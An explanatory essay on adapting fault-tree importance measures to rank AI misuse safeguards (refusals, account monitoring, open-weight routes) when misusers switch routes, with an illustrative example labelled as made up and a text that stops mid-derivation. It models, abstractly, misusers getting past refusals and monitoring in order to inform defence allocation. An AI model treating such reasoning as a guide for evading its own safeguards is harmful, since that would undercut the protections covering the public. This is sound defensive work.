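# Importance rankings of AI safeguards when misusers adapt to defences

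## How importance measures rank safeguards in a fault tree

An importance measure scores each part of a system by how much it affects the chance that the whole system fails. Reliability engineers devised these measures for machinery, and the nuclear industry adopted them because the risk analysis of a power plant covers hundreds of valves, pumps, switches and human actions, too many to give equal attention. Engineers calculate the measures from a fault tree, a diagram that breaks an unwanted outcome into the combinations of smaller events that cause it. Plant managers use the rankings to decide where to focus inspection, maintenance and redesign.

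Writers on AI risk have begun to borrow these tools. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) includes fault trees among its methods for tracing how an AI system could cause harm, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes mapping the pathways to failure with such trees and then assigning a probability to each step. A developer with a limited budget could use the result to decide whether to work on its model's refusals, account monitoring or something else. But much of the harm that worries these writers would be deliberate. A misuser, meaning a person or group trying to cause harm with an AI system's help, can change plans when a safeguard improves, and it is doubtful whether a ranking designed for machinery can account for that.

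### Fault trees, basic events and minimal cut sets

Most accounts of fault tree analysis go back to the *Fault Tree Handbook* of Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), which grew out of a course for staff of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The analyst starts from the outcome to avoid, called the top event, and works backwards to its causes. Gates connect each event to the events below it. Under an OR-gate, the upper event occurs if at least one of the lower events does, and under an AND-gate, it occurs only if all of them do. The analyst stops at the basic events, which are at the bottom of the tree and get their probabilities directly. A tree covers only the faults that its author thinks credible, and someone has to supply the probabilities.

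One of the handbook's examples is a reactor that draws its water through two pumps, side by side, and then through a single valve. The top event is "no flow of water to reactor". Write V for "the valve fails closed" and P1 and P2 for the failure of each pump, and let "+" stand for "or" and "·" for "and". A somewhat clumsy tree for this system gives

T = (P1 + P2 + V) · (V + P1·P2).

Multiplying out produces six terms: P1·V, P1·P2, P2·V, P1·P2 again, V, and V·P1·P2. Since V alone is enough to stop the water, every longer term that contains V is redundant. What remains is

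T = V + P1·P2.

The two surviving terms are the minimal cut sets of the tree. A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event, but would not be if any one of them were removed. Here the reduction only confirms what is obvious from the pipework. In large systems it becomes a serious computing problem. The handbook mentions one tree with 299 basic events and more than 64 million cut sets.

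If the basic events are independent, the probability of a cut set is the product of the probabilities of its members, and the probability of the top event is approximately the sum of the cut set probabilities. Vesely and colleagues call this sum the rare event approximation. It slightly overestimates the true value because it ignores the chance that two cut sets occur together, but the error is within 10 per cent when the total is below 0.1. Suppose that each component in the pumping system fails with probability 0.001. The valve then contributes 0.001 and the pair of pumps 0.000001, for a total of 0.001001. The valve accounts for 99.9 per cent of the risk, so an engineer who wanted a more reliable water supply would start there.

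### Three routes to one harm

The same construction works for a misuser. The following tree is a teaching example with made-up numbers. Its top event is that a given misuser causes some serious harm. Three routes lead to this event, where a route is one complete way for the misuser to cause the harm.

Route A goes through a hosted AI model, which runs on the developer's servers, where the developer can refuse requests and watch accounts. The refusals fail to stop the misuser with probability 0.5. Monitoring then fails to catch the account with probability 0.6, so an attempt by route A succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. Route B goes through an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's controls. Attempts by this route succeed with probability 0.20. On route C the misuser works without AI and succeeds with probability 0.10. Of all misusers,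 70 per cent take route A, 20 per cent route B and 10 per cent route C.

| Route | Share of misusers | Chance of success | Contribution to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, hosted model | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| B, open-weight model | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| C, no AI | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.26 |

In the fault tree, an OR-gate joins the three routes, and each route is an AND-gate that joins the choice of that route to everything that must go wrong along it. The tree has three minimal cut sets. In the first, the misuser chooses the hosted model, and both refusals and monitoring fail. In the second, the misuser chooses the open-weight model and succeeds with it. In the third, the misuser chooses to do without AI and succeeds. Because a misuser in the example takes only one route, no two cut sets can occur together, so the sum of their probabilities, 0.26, is exact.

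The multiplication within route A needs more care, because the handbook warns that such products come out too low when failures share a cause. A misuser skilled enough to talk a model out of its refusals may also be good at hiding from account monitoring. If the same skill defeated both safeguards, route A's probability of success could be as high as 0.5. To address this problem in AND-gates, Vesely and colleagues recommend defining the later event as conditional on the earlier one. The figure of 0.6 is therefore the chance that monitoring misses a misuser whom the refusals have failed to stop.

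### The four measures

Write R for the risk per misuser, w for a route's share of misusers and s for its chance of success. Then

R = w_A·s_A + w_B·s_B + w_C·s_C = 0.26.

The four usual measures require only two more quantities for each route: the risk if attempts by that route never succeeded (s = 0) and the risk if they always succeeded (s = 1). For route A, these risks are 0.05 and 0.75.

The oldest of the four is Birnbaum's, which the mathematician Zygmunt Birnbaum proposed in 1969. In lecture slides that accompany a textbook on system reliability, Rausand, in *Component Importance*, defines it as the partial derivative of the system's reliability with respect to the reliability of one component, or equally as the derivative of the failure probability with respect to that component's chance of failing. It also equals the difference between the two extreme cases:

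Birnbaum = ∂R/∂s = R(s = 1) − R(s = 0).

For route A, the measure is 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.7, which is the route's share of misusers. Since R is linear in each s, multiplying the measure by any change in one route's success gives the exact change in risk. Halving route A's success, from 0.30 to 0.15, lowers the risk by 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.105. Halving route B's success lowers it by only 0.02.

The Fussell-Vesely measure is the probability that at least one minimal cut set containing the event has occurred, given that the top event has occurred. In the example this becomes

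Fussell-Vesely = w·s / R,

and for route A it is 0.21 / 0.26 = 0.81. Among misusers who have caused the harm, in other words, 81 per cent came through the hosted model.

The remaining two are ratios. Risk reduction worth compares the present risk with the risk if the event never happened, and risk achievement worth compares the risk if the event were certain with the present risk:

Risk reduction worth = R / R(s = 0)

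Risk achievement worth = R(s = 1) / R.

Perfect safeguards on the hosted model would cut the risk from 0.26 to 0.05, a factor of 5.2. Safeguards that never stopped anyone would raise it to 0.75, a factor of 2.88. Some writers subtract one from these ratios, and Rausand cautions that the literature does not always define the measures consistently, so comparing published figures requires checking their formulas first.

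| Route | Birnbaum | Fussell-Vesely | Risk reduction worth | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, hosted model | 0.7 | 0.81 | 5.2 | 2.88 |
| B, open-weight model | 0.2 | 0.15 | 1.18 | 1.62 |
| C, no AI | 0.1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 1.35 |

All four measures rank A first, B second and C last. The measures do not always agree. Rausand shows that when a system needs both of two components to work, Birnbaum's measure ranks the less reliable one higher, while risk achievement worth scores them the same. The measures agree here because the most popular route is also the one on which attempts succeed most often.

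The measures begin to diverge on the two safeguards inside route A. Fussell-Vesely gives failed refusals and failed monitoring the same score, 0.81, because both belong to the same cut set, and risk reduction worth gives both 5.2. Birnbaum's measure separates them because it depends on everything in the tree except the event's own probability. Failed refusals score 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and failed monitoring scores 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. Failed refusals score higher because monitoring, the safeguard behind them, is the weaker of the two. Risk achievement worth is 1.81 for failed refusals and 1.54 for failed monitoring, which puts failed monitoring slightly below success with an open-weight model, at 1.62. A developer deciding what to improve would still conclude from Birnbaum, Fussell-Vesely and risk reduction worth that both of the hosted model's safeguards come before anything on the other two routes.

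### Where the measures come from

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study in 1975. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), it was the first large-scale study to use fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system (an event tree works forward from one initiating event to its possible outcomes). According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the nuclear industry began using such assessments only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. NASA had dropped numerical risk analysis after an early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success, and it returned to the method only after the loss of the Challenger in 1986.

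Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) defined the two ratios for the Commission in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*. They intended risk reduction worth for choosing which improvements would lower the risk most, and risk achievement worth for deciding which existing features most needed upkeep, since a feature can already hold the risk down a great deal yet have little room for improvement. Risk reduction worth is therefore the relevant column in the table for a developer deciding which safeguard to strengthen, and route A leads by the widest margin in that column.

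Nuclear analysts still use all four measures to rank equipment and to set priorities for surveillance, maintenance and design (Kim and Lee, 2026, *Development of a Burden Importance Measure for Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assessment*). But the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2000), in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, told the Commission that decisions are best made by calculating how each option would change the frequency of core damage, and that importance measures are useful when this is hard to do. It also doubted the cut-offs. Some applications counted a component as highly significant if its Fussell-Vesely value exceeded 0.005 and its risk achievement worth exceeded 2, or if its Fussell-Vesely value exceeded 0.1 or its risk achievement worth exceeded 100. Other applications used different cut-offs, and nobody knew how any of these choices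 related to the actual risk.

The committee also complained that a group of components can be significant even when none of its members is, and this is true even of the small pumping system. With every failure probability at 0.001, each pump has a Fussell-Vesely value of about 0.001 and a risk achievement worth just under 2, so neither pump meets the cut-off. If both pumps fail, however, the water is certain to stop, and the risk is about a thousand times higher.

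### Why fixed probabilities suit pumps and valves

Each of these measures changes one probability and holds the rest constant, as Rausand states for Birnbaum's derivative. This assumption is a good one for machinery. The *Fault Tree Handbook* usually models a component by a constant failure rate λ, so that the chance of a failure within a time t is 1 − e^(−λt), or roughly λt when that product is small. Its table of representative rates, drawn from the Reactor Safety Study, gives about one failure in 100,000 hours for an electric motor that is already running, or a probability of about 0.00024 over a day's operation. That rate reflects wear, dirt, heat and the quality of maintenance, so if the plant's engineers read the ranking and fit a better valve, the motor still fails about once in 100,000 hours and the calculation behind their choice remains correct.

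Engineers know of cases in which one failure changes the chance of another. A standby unit may start up when the main one stops, or a single technician may miscalibrate every sensor in a room. Vesely and colleagues give methods for both in their handbook, and tell analysts to repeat the analysis after any design change. Kim and Lee go further with their simulated reactor. Where forcing a pump to fail would change the course of the accident, they require analysts to recalculate the water level, because the old calculation would understate the damage. In each case the dependence is physical or procedural, and an analyst can work it out from the plant's design. Deliberate harm hardly figures in this work, although Vesely and colleagues suggest that an analyst studying a submarine might treat "failure under hostile attack" separately from failure in routine operation.

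Critics of fault trees for AI have mostly raised a different problem. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out that classical risk assessment expects analysts to identify the ways a system can fail in advance, which is feasible for well-understood components but much harder for large language models in open-ended use. The three-route example sets that problem aside by assuming that its list of routes is complete and that every probability is correct on the day of the analysis. It is a fixed-probability tree, meaning that its probabilities, including the shares of misusers on each route, do not change when defences change.

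The table's weak point is that it treats the shares as constants and ranks only each route's success. It does this because the shares add up to one, so the share on route A can't vary while the other two stay fixed, as the measures require. But misusers choose a route with some idea of what works. If the developer hardens route A, lowering the chance that an attempt by that route succeeds, some misusers may switch to route B or C, yet every figure in the table is calculated with the shares still at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The risk reduction worth of 5.2 is correct only if seven misusers in ten keep trying the hosted model after it has stopped working for all of them.

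## What hardening one route is worth when misusers can switch

Suppose the developer blocks route A, so that no attempt through the hosted model succeeds, and leaves routes B and C alone. The value of this block depends on what the people who would have used route A do next. The example is small enough to calculate that value for misusers who behave in quite different ways.

### Three misusers and one blocked route

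Some misusers may carry on as before. In this case, fixed shares, the risk falls from 0.26 to 0.05, or by 81 per cent. Risk models for AI do make similar assumptions, odd as it seems to keep trying a closed route. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sketches how a developer could argue that its safeguards keep the risk from an AI assistant low, and includes a model that converts the effort of evading the safeguards into an estimate of yearly risk. The model assumes that novices will make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards, and will only spend longer on evasion. The paper acknowledges that some of the model's assumptions are false, although a modeller can make each of them conservative. The assumption about novices' requests applies within a single route, so it is narrower than fixed shares, but it similarly holds the misuser's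 plan constant.

A better-informed misuser would know how likely each route is to work and would take the best one. This misuser starts on route A, with a 0.30 chance of success, and moves to route B when A closes, with a 0.20 chance. The risk falls by 0.10, or 33 per cent. Game theorists call such a choice a best response, meaning the choice that serves the misuser best, given the defences in place. Computer security has a standard calculation for it, which uses an attack tree, a diagram with the same gates as a fault tree but with an attacker's steps at the bottom. *How hard can it be?* (2024) defines the "max probability" of an attack tree as

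max over all attacks A of ∏ p(a), for the steps a in A,

where each attack A is a set of steps that together reach the attacker's goal and p(a) is the chance that step a succeeds. In the example the largest product is route A's 0.30.

A persistent misuser tries every route. If the attempts are independent, the misuser fails only if all three fail, so the chance of success is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.496. Blocking route A lowers this to 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28, a fall of 44 per cent. An ordinary OR-gate over the successes of the three routes describes this case. The tree that gave 0.26 also had an OR-gate at the top, but each of its branches included the misuser's choice of route, and each misuser chose only once.

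| Misuser | Nothing blocked | A blocked | A and B blocked | Fall from blocking A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 81% |
| Best response | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 33% |
| Persistent | 0.496 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 44% |

Fault trees and attack trees calculate probability differently at an OR-gate. *Attack Trees vs. Fault Trees* (Budde, Kolb and Stoelinga, 2021) shows that in their basic form the two have the same structure and the same minimal cut sets. But a fault tree's OR-gate gives the total probability, which is the sum of the branches less their overlap, while an attack tree's OR-gate gives the probability of the most likely branch. The reason given is that an attacker may choose to try only the most promising attack. One small tree in the paper comes to 0.455 as a fault tree and 0.35 as an attack tree. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti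 and colleagues, 2021), a survey of fourteen methods, describes the same difference, but Kolb and Stoelinga worked on both papers, so this is hardly independent confirmation.

The success probability of an attacker who knows the whole tree is a safe upper bound only for attackers who get one attempt, though *How hard can it be?* treats that attacker as the worst case in general. A persistent misuser with no particular knowledge of the tree succeeds with probability 0.496.

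A misuser may not need several attempts to do this well. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an example with two attack plans, which have 30 and 60 per cent chances of success. An attacker who has to choose without knowing whether either plan would work picks the better one and succeeds with probability 0.60. An attacker who can find out beforehand attacks whenever at least one plan would work, and so succeeds with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72, the same as the OR-gate's figure. The chance of a successful attack is higher in this second case, although Brown and Cox count it as the lowest-risk case for the defender because the attacker sometimes decides not to attack. Something similar could happen with a hosted model, since a misuser can often learn whether it will refuse a request by making the request.

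### The gap rule

Write s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ s₃ for the routes' chances of success, from best to worst. The risk from a misuser who makes one attempt by the best route is

R* = max(s₁, s₂, s₃) = s₁.

The best-response importance of a route is the amount by which R* falls when the defender blocks that route. By the gap rule, blocking the best route lowers R* only by that route's lead over the second best, s₁ − s₂. Once the best route falls below the second best, hardening it further does not lower R*, and neither does hardening any other single route.

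To prove this, suppose the defender hardens only the best route, from s₁ to x. The misuser can now get x on that route or s₂ on the next-best one, so R* becomes max(x, s₂) and the gain is s₁ − max(x, s₂). While x is above s₂, the gain is s₁ − x and grows with further hardening. Once x falls to s₂ or below, the gain stays at s₁ − s₂, because the next-best route is at least as good for the misuser. Hardening any other route instead leaves R* unchanged, because the best route still offers s₁.

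For the three routes, the best-response importance is 0.10 for A and zero for both B and C. With fixed shares, the values are 0.21, 0.04 and 0.01. Route A comes first either way, but the rule limits what work on it can achieve. The hosted model's refusals now fail half the time. If the developer cut that to one time in three, attempts by route A would succeed with probability 0.333 × 0.6 = 0.20, the same as by route B. Improving refusals further would then achieve nothing against misusers who choose their best route, because they would switch to B. Better monitoring would reach the same limit once it missed only 40 per cent of the misusers it faces.

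Fixed shares also undervalue slight hardening. If the developer lowers route A's success from 0.30 to 0.25, a misuser who prefers A loses the full 0.05, but the fixed-share calculation multiplies this by 0.7 and gets 0.035. Hardening A by an amount h is worth 0.7h with fixed shares, and the smaller of h and 0.10 against a best response. The two values are equal at h = 1/7, or about 0.14. Halving route A's success (h = 0.15) is worth 0.105 with fixed shares and 0.10 against a best response, so a developer who planned only to halve it would lose almost nothing by using the simpler tree. With the same tree, a developer who planned to block the route would expect about twice the benefit that a best response leaves.

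The gap also depends on routes the developer does not control. If a stronger open-weight model raised route B's success to 0.30, the best-response value of blocking A would drop to zero, even though the hosted model had not changed. The fixed-share value would still be 0.21. *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (2025) defines an attacker's best response to a given set of defences and gives an example in which one defence alone does not change the attacker's options. The cause there is different, because the two defences work only in combination, but scoring them one at a time would also give each a value of zero.

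### The displaced share

Neither extreme is likely to describe a whole population of misusers. When a developer blocks route A, some people will look for another way and some will lose interest. Let d, the displaced share, be the fraction of misusers who move to another route, and do not give up, when theirs is hardened. Suppose that those who move go to route B, the best one left, and succeed there as often as its present users. The risk after the block is then

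0.05 + 0.7 × d × 0.20 = 0.05 + 0.14d,

and the value of blocking A is

0.26 − (0.05 + 0.14d) = 0.21 − 0.14d.

If everyone gives up, d is 0 and blocking A is worth 0.21. The value falls to 0.14 if half switch routes and to 0.07, a third of the original figure, if all do. Using a fixed-probability tree amounts to assuming that d = 0, because the arithmetic is the same whether seven misusers in ten give up or keep failing.

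The formula's accuracy depends on its assumption about where displaced misusers go. If they split between B and C in the ratio of the existing shares, two to one, their average chance of success is one in six, and blocking A is worth about 0.21 − 0.12d. Treating d as a constant is also a simplification, since more people would presumably move if the next route were nearly as good as the old one.

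Criminologists make a similar calculation. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides for police, gives the example of a new measure that leads to 100 fewer crimes in one area but 50 more in a comparison area because offenders have moved there. The net reduction is 50, half the reduction in the first area. In the three-route example, losing half the benefit corresponds to d = 0.75. The value is this high because misusers who switch succeed less often on the new route than on the old one.

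Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, have a similar formula for terrorism. Their terrorist is strategic with probability q, and then attacks wherever the expected loss is greatest. Otherwise the terrorist picks targets with fixed probabilities that do not respond to the defences. If an attack is certain to come, the defender's expected loss is

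L = q · max(pᵢxᵢ) + (1 − q) · Σ hᵢpᵢxᵢ,

where pᵢ is the chance that an attack on target i succeeds, xᵢ is the target's value, and hᵢ is the fixed probability of an attack there. With the three routes as targets of equal value, blocking A is worth 0.21 − 0.11q. The coefficient is 0.11 here and 0.14 in the displaced-share formula because every strategic attacker was on route A to begin with, and each loses 0.10. When d = 1, only the seven in ten who were using route A lose that much. Shan and Zhuang write that standard risk analysis may overestimate defences because it ignores adaptation, but they also report the complaint that game theory credits terrorists with too much knowledge and calculation. A parameter such as q or d lets an analyst take a position between these, provided that somebody can estimate it. Probably nobody can do so with much precision for AI misuse, though an analyst who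 leaves it out has still chosen a value.

### Valuing the next route after a block

Once the developer has blocked route A, the old shares undervalue blocking route B. They put only two misusers in ten on B, so blocking it looks worth just 0.04. Against a best response it is worth 0.10, because the misuser switches from B to C and the chance of success drops from 0.20 to 0.10. The displaced-share model gives nearly the same answer. If everyone on A has moved to B, nine misusers in ten are now there, and if they would all move on to C, blocking B is worth 0.9 × (0.20 − 0.10) = 0.09. A developer or government that kept using the old table would first overvalue work on the hosted model and then undervalue work on open-weight models by more than half.

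Vesely and colleagues told analysts to repeat a fault tree analysis after any design change, but repeating it here with the same three shares would reproduce the error. The analyst would have to estimate the shares again, and the evidence for them arrives only after misusers have switched routes. Publishing the ranking might even cause them to switch. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker who reads the defender's ranking of five possible attacks. The attacker avoids the two ranked most likely, because defences may be ready for them, and the two ranked least likely, because they may not work, and attempts the one in the middle. The ranking is then wrong because the attacker has read it. This decision rule is contrived, but the argument applies to any attacker who takes the defender's expectations into account.

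Böhme and Moore (2010) modelled repeated switching in computer security as an "iterated weakest link". In each round the defender chooses which threats to protect against, and the attacker then exploits the cheapest one left open, if it is profitable. In their illustration there are 25 threats. The cheapest attack costs the attacker $15,000, each further one is expected to cost $1,000 more, and a successful attack costs the defender $25,000. If the defender knows these costs exactly, the best plan is to install 11 defences. No attacks follow, because the cheapest one still open would cost $26,000, more than the $25,000 at stake. The first nine defences alone would achieve nothing, because the attacker would move to the next threat and do the same damage. Ranking the defences by the attacks each one stopped last year would put the first at the top and the eleventh at the bottom.

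Böhme and Moore find that a defender who is unsure which threats are cheapest can get a higher return by protecting less at first and learning the weak points from attacks. At a moderate level of uncertainty, this raises the return on security spending from 31.2 to 52.8 per cent, but also raises the share of rounds with an attack from 2.4 to 6.1 per cent. The approach is reasonable for a bank that loses a modest sum each time, but would be a poor choice where the harm is so serious that one successful attack is too many, as it is in most of the AI risk models.

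### A step that every route needs

Switching does not help a misuser whose new route includes the same obstacle as the old one. Suppose that causing the harm requires some controlled material whichever route the misuser takes, and that the figures of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 already include the chance of obtaining it. If sellers check their customers more carefully and halve that chance, the routes' success rates fall to 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. With fixed shares the risk becomes

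0.7 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.13,

which is half of 0.26. Against a best response it becomes 0.15, which is half of 0.30. The proof for any number of routes is that halving every term halves both a weighted sum and a maximum. The persistent misuser does slightly better, with a risk of 0.273 after the change, or 55 per cent of the original 0.496, if each attempt needs a new purchase. If one purchase serves for every attempt, the risk halves here too.

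The result also holds for misusers with different preferences. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) models an attacker who picks one of two assets and a defender who does not know which asset the attacker values more. If the attacker has no better option than attacking, the probability of an attack on the first asset depends only on the ratio between the attack's chances of success on the two assets. Halving both chances keeps the ratio the same, so no attacker has a reason to switch assets, and the expected loss halves. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) also separates resources that protect one site from border defence, intelligence and counterterrorist operations, which protect all sites if they succeed.

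Switching can change the order of a ranking. With fixed shares, blocking route A is worth 0.21 and halving the shared step is worth 0.13, so the developer's own safeguards come first. Against a best response, the values are 0.10 and 0.15, so halving the shared step comes first. In the displaced-share model, the two measures are equally good when 0.21 − 0.14d = 0.13, which gives d = 4/7, or about 57 per cent. Route C involves no AI, so any step shared by all three routes must be one that misusers need even without AI. Suppliers or governments are more likely than AI developers to be able to make that step harder.

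### Exactly when fixed probabilities mislead

A single condition covers most of these cases. Let a defender harden a route so that its chance of success falls to x, and suppose that some of the misusers on it leave. Of those who leave, a share d moves to another route, where they succeed with probability t, and the others give up. The people who stay succeed with probability x, as the fixed-probability tree predicts, so any error comes from the people who leave. The tree still counts each of them as succeeding with probability x, when on average they succeed with probability d·t. It therefore overstates the value of the hardening if

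d·t > x,

understates it if d·t < x, and gets it right if the two are equal or if nobody leaves. When the defender blocks the route completely, x is 0, and the tree overstates the value whenever anyone moves to a route that sometimes works. If the hardening is partial, overstatement takes more switching. With route A at 0.10 and route B at 0.20, more than half of those who leave have to move. If x is above t, the tree can't overstate the value at all.

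When an estimate understates the value of hardening a route, the main cause is that misusers give up. Suppose that a misuser takes the best route but only bothers if the chance of success is at least 0.25. Hardening route A from 0.30 to 0.24 then removes the whole risk, but the gap rule would put the gain at 0.06 and the fixed-share calculation at 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.042. The gap rule assumes that the misuser will always attempt something. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Don't be discouraged by the displacement doomsters* rejects the idea that offenders are compelled to commit crimes whatever stands in their way, and cites evidence that people choose whether to offend as well as where and when. The Center's guides also describe a "diffusion of benefits", in which crime falls in places that the new measure did not cover. In the example, this would mean that blocking the hosted model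 put some people off routes B and C too, which would also make the tree's figure too low. Whether diffusion is more common than displacement is a question for field evidence. The Center reads that evidence as showing that displacement, where it occurs, tends to be smaller than the gains.

In the worst case, hardening raises the risk, because misusers move to a route that does more harm. Let H be the harm done by a success on the new route, measured in units of the harm done by a success on the old one. Blocking a route on which attempts succeed with probability s makes matters worse if

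d·t·H > s.

For routes A and B this means d·H > 1.5. If every misuser on A moves to B, and a success there does twice as much harm, expected harm rises from 0.30 to 0.37. Bier finds that a defender can make an asset "too secure" in this sense, and might do better to waste money than to harden an already safe asset further. The guides for police call the corresponding outcome "malign" displacement.

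Hardening a route can't backfire if the misuser already chooses the route with the greatest expected harm. The risk then equals the highest expected harm across all routes, and lowering the harm from one route cannot raise that maximum. Shan and Zhuang assume that the terrorist values each target as the government does, so their model rules out backfiring. Bier does not make this assumption, because attackers may care about publicity, cost or difficulty as well as damage. Hardening can backfire only if misusers want something other than the harm the defender is measuring, or were using a less harmful route than they could have.

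Brown and Cox have a hypothetical example of the latter. Call the two types of attack in it X and Y. Past records show that 505 of 1,100 attacks of type X succeeded, or 46 per cent, against 110 of 1,011 of type Y, or 11 per cent. A defender with money for one of them would harden X and would not worry if some attackers switched to Y. But the records mix elite attackers with ordinary ones:

| Attackers | Type X succeeded | Type Y succeeded |
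|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Each group does about twice as well with type Y. Y looks like the weaker type only because ordinary attackers make nearly all the attempts with it. If all 1,100 attackers on X switched, about 919 of them would succeed, whereas the bottom row of the table suggests about 120. The elite figure for Y rests on eleven attacks, which would be a small sample in real data, and the example doesn't explain why elite attackers had mostly chosen the type that worked less often. Brown and Cox's arithmetic still shows that t, in the conditions above, has to be the success rate the displaced misusers would have on the new route. The present users of that route may be a poor guide to that rate. The tree's figure of 0.20 for route B describes people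 who chose an open-weight model while the hosted one was still available. A misuser who could get past both refusals and monitoring might do considerably better with the open-weight model.

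## Spreading a defence budget against the worst case

A developer with a fixed budget of money and staff time can usually harden one route a lot or several routes a little. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) works out how a defender should divide one limited resource among several sites. When the threat is random, the defender should concentrate spending on the sites where each unit has the most impact, but when the opponent is strategic, the defender should spread it to reduce the potential damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither plan matches the common practice of allocating money proportionally.

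### Two rules for the same budget

Both results rest on a linear model. Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum (2012), in *Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting*, extend it to several kinds of resource, but the version with one resource is enough for the three routes. Let sᵢ be the chance of success on route i before the defender spends anything, yᵢ the spending on that route, and aᵢ the reduction that each unit of spending buys. After hardening, the chance of success is

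sᵢ − aᵢyᵢ,

which cannot fall below zero, so there is no point in spending more on a closed route. Total spending cannot exceed the budget K.

If the shares of misusers are fixed at wᵢ, the defender wants to minimise

Σ wᵢ(sᵢ − aᵢyᵢ).

Each unit of spending on route i lowers this sum by wᵢaᵢ, so the defender should completely close the route with the highest wᵢaᵢ, then the next highest, until the money runs out. Golany and colleagues prove that a defender with one resource never needs to leave more than one site partly protected. Since a route's share is also its Birnbaum measure, this plan follows the Birnbaum ranking, adjusted for cost.

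A defender who expects misusers to switch can instead use minimax, which means choosing defences so that the worst outcome the misuser can bring about is as small as possible. Call that worst outcome θ. A plan achieves θ only if it spends at least (sᵢ − θ)/aᵢ on every route that starts above θ, and the best plan spends exactly that:

yᵢ = max(sᵢ − θ, 0) / aᵢ,

with θ set so that the amounts add up to K. In practice the defender hardens the best route until it is no better than the second, then hardens both together until they are no better than the third, and so on. This is levelling. Routes that are already below θ get nothing.

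In this example, the defender has a budget of 0.15, and each 0.01 spent on a route lowers its success probability by 0.01. The fixed-share rule spends the whole budget on route A, which 70 per cent of misusers use, and lowers its success probability from 0.30 to 0.15. A misuser who can switch then takes route B and succeeds with probability 0.20. The minimax rule spends the first 0.10 on lowering A to 0.20, the same as B, and splits the remaining 0.05 equally between them, so both end at 0.175.

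| Plan | A | B | C | Worst case | Risk with fixed shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spending | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Fixed-share rule | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.155 |
| Minimax | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.10 | 0.175 | 0.1675 |
| In proportion to Fussell-Vesely | 0.179 | 0.177 | 0.094 | 0.179 | 0.170 |

The last two columns show the trade-off in planning for the worst case. The minimax plan moves 0.025 of the budget from a route used by seven in ten misusers to one used by two in ten. If nobody switches, this raises the risk by 0.025 × 0.5 = 0.0125. If everybody switches, it lowers the risk by 0.025. A proportional split comes close to levelling here only because of the numbers in this example, and it is slightly worse than the minimax plan in both cases.

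The linear model probably exaggerates the contrast, because it has no diminishing returns. Shan and Zhuang assume that an attack's chance of success falls exponentially with spending, so each extra dollar on a target achieves less than the one before. Under this assumption, a defender who uses fixed probabilities also spreads the money. The two rules give the same allocation if the non-strategic terrorist is equally likely to attack each target, since both then equalise the expected loss across the targets that get money.

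The model also treats each route as a single thing to harden, but route A has two safeguards in series. *Optimal Layered Defense For Site Protection* (Asamov, Yamangil and colleagues, 2022) models two rings of inspection around a stadium. The chances of slipping past each ring multiply, so the objective is neither convex nor concave, and standard solvers could not handle it reliably. The chances of getting past the hosted model's refusals and monitoring also multiply. If a percentage point off the failure rate costs the same for both, the developer should put everything it spends on route A into refusals, because their Birnbaum measure starts higher than monitoring's and stays higher as refusals improve. The developer can therefore spread its budget across alternative routes while concentrating its spending within each one.

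### Equilibrium weights

The minimax plan also produces an importance measure, which comes from looking at the problem from the misuser's side. In the game that Golany and colleagues analyse, both sides choose at the same time. The misuser cannot see the spending, and picks a probability vᵢ of using each route. A defender who knew these probabilities would spend the whole budget wherever aᵢvᵢ was highest. If λ is that highest value, the misuser's chance of success is

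Σ sᵢvᵢ − Kλ, with aᵢvᵢ ≤ λ for every route,

and the misuser wants the probabilities that make it as large as possible. In linear programming this is the dual of the defender's problem, and the two problems have the same optimal value. The probabilities that solve it are the equilibrium weights.

With the budget of 0.15, a misuser who always used route A would succeed with probability 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15, because the defender would put everything there. A misuser who chose evenly among all three routes would get 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15 as well. Choosing evenly between A and B gives

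½ × 0.30 + ½ × 0.20 − ½ × 0.15 = 0.175,

which is the same figure as the minimax plan's worst case. The defender can hold the misuser to 0.175 and the misuser can be sure of getting 0.175, so neither can improve on it. The equilibrium weights are therefore ½ for A, ½ for B and zero for C. Because the two values are equal, a developer that follows the minimax plan loses nothing by letting misusers see it.

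These weights correspond to Birnbaum's measure. While the defender is levelling A and B, the worst case is

θ = (s_A + s_B − K) / 2,

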